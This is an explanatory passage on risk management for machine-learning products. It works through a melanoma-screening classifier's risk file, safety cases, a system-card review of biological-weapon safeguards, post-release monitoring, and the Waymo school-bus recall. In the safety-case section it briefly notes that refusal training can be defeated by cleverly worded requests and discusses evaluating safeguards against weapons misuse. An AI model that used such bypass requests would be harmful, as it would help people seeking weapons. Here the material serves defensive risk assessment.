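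The ISO guide goes through ISO 14971 clause by clause, adding points about machine learning without changing the standard's requirements. NSF describes a catalogue of questions for finding hazards, which the guide says is not a checklist, and a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning. Under the guide, makers should also track versions of the device, the model, the training data and the test data separately. For the skin-photo company, these records would show whether the single miss in 46 came from the model now on sale or an earlier one.

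The final draft of the guide, which ISO put to a vote in August 2025, advises makers to set acceptance criteria at the start of development. Its outline puts the disclosure of significant residual risks under its own heading, separate from the judgement on whether the overall risk is acceptable.

The published guide excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF considers this self-contradictory, because such models fit the guide's definition of machine learning. The exclusion is hardest to apply to mixed systems, such as a language model restricted to choosing between two answers. If the skin-photo company had built its classifier on a large general-purpose model, it would have to decide for itself whether the guide applied and justify the decision in its file.

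NSF complains that the guide rarely explains how to measure things, including how to determine the sample size for each patient population and the reliability of labels. The guide could therefore prompt the company to ask whether it had tested enough melanomas on dark skin, but would not explain how to arrive at the number 46. A worked method would have suited most devices, although no single sample size could suit them all, and NSF allows that the omission may be appropriate for a document of this type. Without such a method, an assessor may receive two well-formatted files that cite the same clause but rest on very different amounts of evidence.

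### Whether a warning counts as risk reduction

The company warns doctors in its instructions that the tool can miss melanomas on dark skin. It is disputed whether European rules let the company count that warning as a reduction in risk.

The strict reading comes from an annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, which instructed manufacturers not to count information given to users as reducing risk any further. On this reading, the company must inform doctors but calculate the risk as though none of them read the instructions.

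Johner Institute's *Risk mitigation through information* argues that the annex confused two kinds of information. A list of residual risks, which the Medical Device Regulation requires, describes what may still go wrong. A safety instruction tells the doctor what to do about a risk, such as "refer any mole that has bled, whatever the tool's answer". Johner Institute notes that the regulation includes information among its types of risk control, so there is no general ban on counting it as one. General guidance on ISO 14971 also separates "information for safety" from "disclosure of residual risk", according to the contents list given by DIN, the German standards body.

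Johner Institute has the better argument under current law. The 2012 annex covered older directives that the Medical Device Regulation has replaced. BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* explains that the 2021 edition has new annexes for the current regulations, and that a regulation's definitions take precedence over the standard's where they differ. But an assessor may still follow the strict reading.

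The company can satisfy both readings by assuming in its estimate that the warning does not reduce the risk. If a trial later shows that an instruction changes what doctors do, the company can report that effect on a separate line. Without such a trial, neither reading justifies counting a warning as a risk reduction, since clinicians in earlier studies followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

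### A complete entry and a poor one

The table shows two entries for the same hazard and the same tool. Both are invented.

| Field | Complete entry | Poor entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool returns "do not refer" for a photograph of a melanoma on dark skin | Bias |
| Causes | Few training images of dark skin; wrong labels; blurred photographs; doctors who trust the tool too much | Insufficient data |
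| Controls and evidence | Retraining: misses fell from 15 to 6 in 50. Dermatologist review of doubtful photographs: caught 3 of those 6. Blur check: retakes resolved 2 of the other 3. All three together: 1 miss in 46 new melanomas. Warning to doctors: no credit | Retraining, guardrails and a warning. Overall accuracy: 97% |
| Rejected alternatives | Withdraw the tool: doctors alone miss 10 a year. Refer everyone: up to 10,000 appointments, more than the clinics have. Lower the review threshold: 1,600 more reviews for 2 more cancers, measured with the old model | None |
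| Estimated residual risk | 1 missed cancer a year, possibly fatal | Low: 0.4 × 0.2 × 15 = 1.2 a year |
| Bound shown by testing | Below 5 a year with 95% confidence, provided that doctors retake every rejected photograph | Blank |
| Untested conditions | Melanomas on the soles and under the nails; older phones; the effect of years of use on how carefully doctors look | None known |
| New risks from the controls | Longer waits for patients with harmless moles; sharp photographs of dark skin that the blur check wrongly rejects; more trust in the tool's remaining wrong answers | None |
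| Who accepted the risk | The medical director, with name, date, signature and software version | Risk team |
| What reopens the decision | Any retraining or change of threshold; a new type of phone; more than 1 in 20 retake requests ignored; more than 800 reviews a year; 4 confirmed misses in 12 months | Annual review |

The poor entry names a hazard whose occurrences nobody can count. Its accuracy figure doesn't help, because a tool that never referred anyone would be 99.5% accurate. The entry also doesn't list the controls separately, so an engineer who wanted to remove the blur check to speed up the software couldn't tell from it that the check prevents two missed cancers a year.

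The figure of 1.2 is the most misleading part of the poor entry because it happens to be close to the true figure. It comes from the product rule, which was wrong for retraining and dermatologist review, and it leaves out the blur check. The same method could be badly wrong after the next retraining.

An entry of "None known" under untested conditions could mean that the company looked and found nothing, or that it never looked. Feakins and colleagues use the term *risk owner* for the person who decides whether to accept a risk or spend more on reducing it. A committee without a named member can't fill that role, and an entry of "Risk team" leaves an investigator with nobody to ask. With only an annual review, a model retrained in February could run until December before anyone reconsidered the risk.

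The complete entry also has a weakness, but readers can see it. The tested bound assumes that doctors take a second photograph every time the software asks, and it is so close to the limit of 5 that it would no longer be below the limit if they ignored a third of the requests. The medical director might reasonably accept the risk for only six months, until the company knows how often doctors take the second photograph.

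The company also needs to decide how to handle each untested condition. For melanomas on the soles, it could let the tool add a referral but not advise against one until the company has enough photographs for a test.

The number of misses that reopens the decision is a compromise. If the tool misses one melanoma a year on average, chance alone would produce four or more misses in a year about once in 50 years. A trigger of two would be reached by chance in about one year out of four, and people would soon stop taking it seriously.

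### One hazard and the overall residual risk

The entry covers one hazard, but the tool's file will have others, such as missed melanomas on light skin, unnecessary referrals and leaked photographs. The maker has to judge each of these risks and then the *overall residual risk*, which is the risk that remains from the product as a whole.

The overall judgement can fail even when every entry passes. Suppose the entry for melanomas on dark skin relies on dermatologists for 800 reviews a year, and two other entries each rely on the same dermatologists for 600. None of these workloads looks excessive alone, but together they come to 2,000 reviews, or about 333 hours at 10 minutes each. If the company pays for only 133 hours, the dermatologists will have about 4 minutes per case, and every entry based on careful review will be wrong.

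The company can only sometimes add up the risks. It can add missed melanomas on light and dark skin because the harm is the same, but a late cancer diagnosis and an unnecessary biopsy have no obvious common unit. ISO 14971 lets the maker choose the method but requires it to be described in the risk management plan. For the skin-photo tool, a sensible method would be for clinicians to review all the remaining harms together, compare them with the cancers the tool finds, and check which controls share the same people or equipment.

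### Turning the records into a safety case

A file can contain all the right documents but no argument for why they justify releasing the product. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for AI safety cases because it places evidence directly beneath a claim, with no argument to connect the two. For the skin-photo tool, the claim is that fewer than 5 melanomas a year on dark skin will go undetected, and the evidence is one miss in 46 melanomas. The file also needs reasons to believe that those 46 resemble the melanomas family doctors will photograph, and that doctors and dermatologists will behave as they did in the test.

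Many safety cases present this argument as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation*. The main claim is at the top and splits into smaller claims, and the lowest claims each have a reference to data or test results beneath them. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then find the step that looks weak.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of a safety case for machine learning. SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and the safety case covers the component that recognises them. The case combines requirements for what the images used to build the component must cover with a check for unfamiliar inputs while the system runs.

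Test results provide little evidence about images unlike any in the data, so the argument also needs a check that detects such images. The check will pass any image that looks familiar, so it is useful only if the data within its boundary are good. Neither the tests nor the check would catch a pedestrian whom the system overlooks in an ordinary-looking scene. The case also covers a narrow set of simulated driving conditions, so it is more useful as a model for writing such an argument than as evidence about real cars.

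UK nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and many other industries followed. Safety cases also have a long history of going wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made, and they cite Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan.

Their main complaint about safety cases for advanced AI is that most begin too late. Developers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing alarming. In aviation, the argument covers the engineering decisions made throughout development as well as the test flights. The skin-photo company's safety case should therefore include how the company chose the hospitals, checked the labels and decided which blurred photographs to keep.

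Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases make developers reason worse, and would rather they focus on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case includes collecting such evidence, starting early in development. This answers the complaint about timing, but people writing a document to win approval still have a reason to leave out awkward results. The company could reduce that temptation by having someone outside the project write a section on the best reasons not to release the tool.

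### Arguing about a hazard that remains

If a maker removes a hazard, the argument can be short, because the maker only has to show that it is gone. A hazard that remains needs a longer argument, with a reason for not removing it, evidence for each control and a decision on what is left. Feakins and colleagues work through a language model that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon:

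1. The ability comes from the training data, which are too large for developers to remove all the relevant material.
2. Developers train the model on human ratings so that it declines harmful requests. This works imperfectly.
3. They add *deliberative alignment*, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
4. The risk owner decides whether to accept what is left.

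The structure is sound, but a reviewer should send this version back because it goes straight from "we can't remove everything" to training the model to refuse. A developer can also filter out part of the material, and the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the training computation. The case should either include filtering or explain why the developer rejected it.

Both controls also work by further training the same model, so one cleverly worded request might defeat both. The argument therefore needs a test of the two together or a guardrail outside the model. The example ends with the risk owner accepting a greater tendency to flatter users, a side effect of training on human ratings. That belongs in the record as a new risk from a control, but the owner also has to accept the chance that someone gets help with a weapon, which the example doesn't estimate.

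Extreme harms create a further problem. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity might seem infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is still infinite, so halving the probability would appear to achieve nothing. They suggest ALARP as a way out, but this doesn't help, because no cost is grossly out of proportion to preventing an infinite loss. A developer would have to give the harm a finite value or set a separate limit on its probability, and should record in the safety case who chose the number.

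### What a system card states about biological weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one language model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In terms of the skin-photo example, this is mitigation, because the underlying model keeps the ability and the safeguards limit who can use it.

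MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, explains that the assessment concentrates on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work, a threshold called CB-2. The assessment uses this higher threshold because Anthropic already treats several of its models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

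Anthropic assumes that a beginner could do harm with a model even if it is found to be below CB-2, which a reader could easily miss. The risk from beginners depends on how well the safeguards work, but the card's summary of them gives no failure rate. For a general-use model, that rate matters as much as the CB-2 result.

MCNAIR criticizes the evidence for the higher threshold. As far as it knows, the September card added no automated CB-2 tests, and the newest one is an RNA design task that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. MCNAIR asks Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run more evaluations with people and commission independent risk assessments. An old test can still be good, but a developer that relies on one should explain why it is still difficult enough for a newer model.

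Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, meaning risk from the model's own unwanted behaviour. It describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall and reports no new concerning alignment properties. This kind of comparison saves work and is often reasonable. For biological weapons, the comparison would be weaker if it rested on overall capability alone, because a model that is worse at most tasks can still be better at designing a virus.

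A public card can't contain everything in the skin-photo entry. Publishing the exact requests that get past Anthropic's safeguards would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic could instead give the requests to an independent assessor and publish the assessor's name, the kinds of attack they tried and the overall failure rate. Readers would then know how much of the evidence someone outside the company had checked.

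## Checking the layers after release

The skin-photo company recorded a residual risk of 1 missed melanoma a year, but that figure holds only while all three controls work as they did in the test. After release, doctors buy new phones, staff find shortcuts and engineers update the software. The company needs to notice when a layer weakens, and it would find out far too late if it waited for missed cancers.

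### Signals that arrive before the harm

Suppose the check that sends doubtful photographs to a dermatologist fails on the day of release. The retrained model and the blur check still work, so the tool misses about 4 melanomas a year instead of 1. That is one extra miss every four months, and each patient may not come back with a larger mole for months. The trigger in the company's record, 4 confirmed misses in 12 months, could take well over a year to go off.

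The share of photographs that the check sends for review changes at once. In a working week, the tool reads 200 photographs from patients with dark skin, and the released version normally sends about 16 of them (8%) for review. If the share falls to 3%, it sends 6. A working check would send 6 or fewer by chance in only about one week in 330, so the company has good evidence of a change within days.

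The change may still be harmless, since better phone cameras, for example, could produce fewer doubtful photographs. To find out, the company can rerun a fixed set of photographs that the check flagged before release. If they no longer trigger the check, something in the software has changed, but if they still do, the incoming photographs have probably changed.

| Layer | Signal available within days or weeks | What a change may mean |
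|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Share of photographs that get "refer", by skin tone and type of phone | New cameras, different patients or a faulty update |
| Dermatologist review | Share of photographs sent, and time spent on each | A disabled check, a threshold that no longer suits the model, or rushed reviewers |
| Blur check | Share of photographs rejected, and share of retake requests ignored | A check that rejects good photographs, or doctors who have given up on it |
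| Family doctor | How often the doctor refers a patient after "do not refer" | Doctors who rely on the tool too much |

These signals measure activity, not how many cancers are found. The check could keep sending 8% of photographs but choose the wrong ones, so the company still has to collect biopsy results and cancer-registry records, however late they arrive.

### Layers that hide each other's failures

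If a popular new phone processed colours differently, the retrained model could become as weak as the old one, with 15 misses a year instead of 6. Based on the earlier test, dermatologist review would catch 12 of those 15, so the number getting past both layers would stay at 3. Anyone watching only that total would not notice that the model had become weaker.

The dermatologists would catch 12 melanomas a year that the model missed, up from 3. The company should therefore count how many melanomas each layer catches. Otherwise it may not discover that the model has decayed until the review check also fails.

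People also switch off or weaken guardrails on purpose, usually for ordinary reasons. A clinic with a full waiting room asks to have the blur check turned off for an afternoon, and nobody turns it back on. A manager with a backlog of reviews raises the threshold, which shortens the queue but lets more melanomas through. The software should log who changed each setting and restore it automatically after a fixed time. It should also report the signals for each clinic separately, because one clinic with no retake requests would barely change the average across a hundred clinics.

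### Suspending the tool and rolling back

The company's record lists the events that reopen the decision to accept the risk, but a review can take weeks, so someone on duty should be able to suspend the tool the same day without asking a sales manager. Restarting it can be slower and should require approval from the medical director, who accepted the risk.

Suspending the tool completely is not always the safest response. Without the review check, the tool misses about 4 melanomas a year, while doctors working alone miss 10. A better interim measure would be to let the tool add referrals but never advise against one. A melanoma would then go undetected only if both the tool and the doctor missed it, which would happen at most 4 times a year if doctors look as carefully as they would without the tool.

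To roll back to an earlier version, the company has to store the model, the review threshold and the blur settings together, because nobody has tested an old model with a new threshold. It also needs an earlier version worth returning to, and the only one doctors have used is the one the company withdrew. For this first release, the company has to restrict use or withdraw the system instead.

### Changing a released model

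Clause 10 of ISO's machine-learning guide covers this stage. According to NSF, the clause separates three options because they affect risk management differently.

*Concept improvement* revisits the design. In the final draft of the guide, ISO (2025) describes concept development as the stage that produces the untrained model, the learning algorithm and the acceptance criteria. Building a separate model for dark skin would presumably count as concept improvement. *Retraining* keeps the design and sets the model's parameters again after a period of use, for example when the company adds new photographs. In *continuous learning*, the model keeps changing its own parameters from patient data while doctors use it.

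Continuous learning would be a poor fit for the skin-photo tool. Biopsy results come mostly from referred patients, so the new training data would include few of the melanomas the model had wrongly cleared. Each update could also make the guardrail less effective before anyone had tested it with the updated model.

NSF writes that the risk management plan should now define what triggers retraining, when to roll back and how often to check for *drift*, a gradual change in inputs or performance, wherever such monitoring matters to safety. If a plan doesn't define these, NSF calls that the first gap to close. The guide sets no thresholds for drift, so the company has to calculate for itself whether a fall from 8% to 3% is alarming.

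In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise some changes to a device in advance. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application for each. Such a plan could cover retraining the skin-photo tool on more photographs of dark skin, but not a version for patients to use at home, because that would change what the tool is for.

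The tests in the plan should cover the guardrail as well as the model, because retraining can make a threshold useless. Suppose, for simplicity, that the review check uses only entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is, and flags anything above 0.30. The old model gives one melanoma a 12% probability of being cancer. This is too low for a referral, but the entropy is 0.37, so a dermatologist sees the photograph. The retrained model gives the same melanoma a probability of 5%, which lowers the entropy to 0.20, so the check no longer flags the photograph and the patient is sent home without a dermatologist seeing it.

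The model was wrong both times, but the second time its confidence was too high to trigger the check. Lowering the threshold until the check again sends 8% of photographs may not help, because the extra photographs may not include this one. A plan that allowed retraining and tested only the model's accuracy could let through an update that leaves patients worse off.

### Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

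A software update had a similar effect on the driverless taxis of Waymo, an Alphabet company. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's software also had a feature that kept its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses.

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a software version with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. According to the company's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, the software then sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The feature that made this classification was older and had not caused the problem before. It failed because the predictions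 it relied on had changed.

The version was in wide use by mid-September. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when its own monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta event from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that other such incidents were likely, partly because the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

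Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in these events. On 30 October a safety committee approved an urgent change so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. Waymo installed the change across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

The Austin school district had separate evidence, because all 519 of its buses carry cameras. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the company's software updates. In one, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. The total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless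 Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

| Period | Violations recorded in Austin |
|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025, before the update | 14 |
| 5 to 17 November, while Waymo installed it | 5 |
| 17 November to mid-January 2026, with every car updated | 5 |

The other counts differ slightly. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23 for Austin in late January.

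The district treated the five violations after 5 November as proof that the update did not work, although some of those cars may still have had the old software. The recordings it released end on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish installing the update until three days later.

The last row of the table is a fairer test, and the result is disappointing. If school holidays took up about three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced about 8 violations. A count of 5 or fewer would then happen by chance about one time in five, even if the update had no effect. The number of Waymo cars on the road may also have changed, so these counts show neither a clear improvement nor a complete failure.

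On 10 December Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The filing describes the update that every car had received by 17 November, though many accounts treat it as a second repair. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman counts "two failed fixes" and asks why anyone should believe the company's next assurance. The question is reasonable even if there had been only one fix by then.

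Waymo also collected more data in early December, when it brought two cars to a district parking lot for a four-hour session. The district supplied staff and seven buses from different manufacturers. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that the company wanted to review various light patterns and conditions. The district's head of transportation said that two or three more violations followed. Waymo would have needed time to use the data, so these violations don't show that the data were useless. But the session could only help with part of the problem, because the parking lot had no traffic and no children crossing the road.

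One of the January violations had a different cause from the defect in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. No change to the priority-vehicle feature could have prevented this failure of the human check.

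Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB added the event to its investigation. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect and what caused the later incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents came after November 2025. That doesn't match the Austin count up to January, so NHTSA is presumably including later events or other cities.

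Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Eight months without a citation is much better than 1.5 violations a week, though the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### The request to stop driving at school hours

In its letter of 20 November, the district also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Those hours make up about a third of the day and include both rush hours. Atlanta's schools, which had recorded nine violations since May 2025, also asked Waymo not to offer rides when children were arriving or leaving.

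Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused the district's request. The school police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

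Waymo gave fuller reasons in January, reported in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. It said that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the violations had led to a collision, and that it was confident the cars did better around buses than human drivers.

Zero collisions in 24 violations is limited evidence of safety, because it is consistent with a collision risk of up to 12% per violation. The real risk is probably much lower, because the cars could still detect and brake for pedestrians while passing a bus. On 23 January, a child ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. She had minor injuries. The incident apparently didn't involve a bus. Waymo estimated, using its own model, that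 an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Human drivers are also a serious part of the problem. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus that the Waymo car did. If Waymo suspended service during school hours, some of its passengers would travel with human drivers instead, which could cancel part of the benefit.

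But comparing Waymo with human drivers requires the number of violations per stopped school bus encountered. Waymo's public figure of "thousands" of weekly encounters is too vague to settle the comparison. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and which of the company's processes could lead it to ground the fleet or restrict where and when its cars drove.

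The restriction would have worked whatever the cause, which is the strongest reason for it. Waymo linked 12 citations to the priority-vehicle defect, all before 15 November, so at least 7 of the district's first 19 violations were not among them. The company may have repaired that defect completely and still had cars passing buses for other reasons, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Keeping the cars off the road would have prevented nearly all encounters with Austin's school buses while engineers looked for those reasons. Waymo could also have enforced the restriction easily, because it owns every car.

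Waymo has accepted a restriction for another hazard, flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's finding that year that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. The permanent fix was still in development, and Waymo had meanwhile tightened its weather limits and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026). Floods are rare, so that restriction probably disrupted service far less than losing both rush hours on every school day would have. Waymo also had no finished repair for flooding, whereas it thought it had one for the school buses.

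By 20 November that belief was no longer enough to justify driving at school hours. Waymo had promised an improvement, but the violations had continued, and nobody could yet tell whether they came from cars still running the old software or from a failure of the new software. A short restriction in one city would have been a small sacrifice to find out. Waymo could have kept testing during those hours with a trained driver at the wheel, ready to brake. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without a violation would have occurred by chance only about 5% of the time, so two such weeks would have been a reasonable first condition for letting the driverless cars return.
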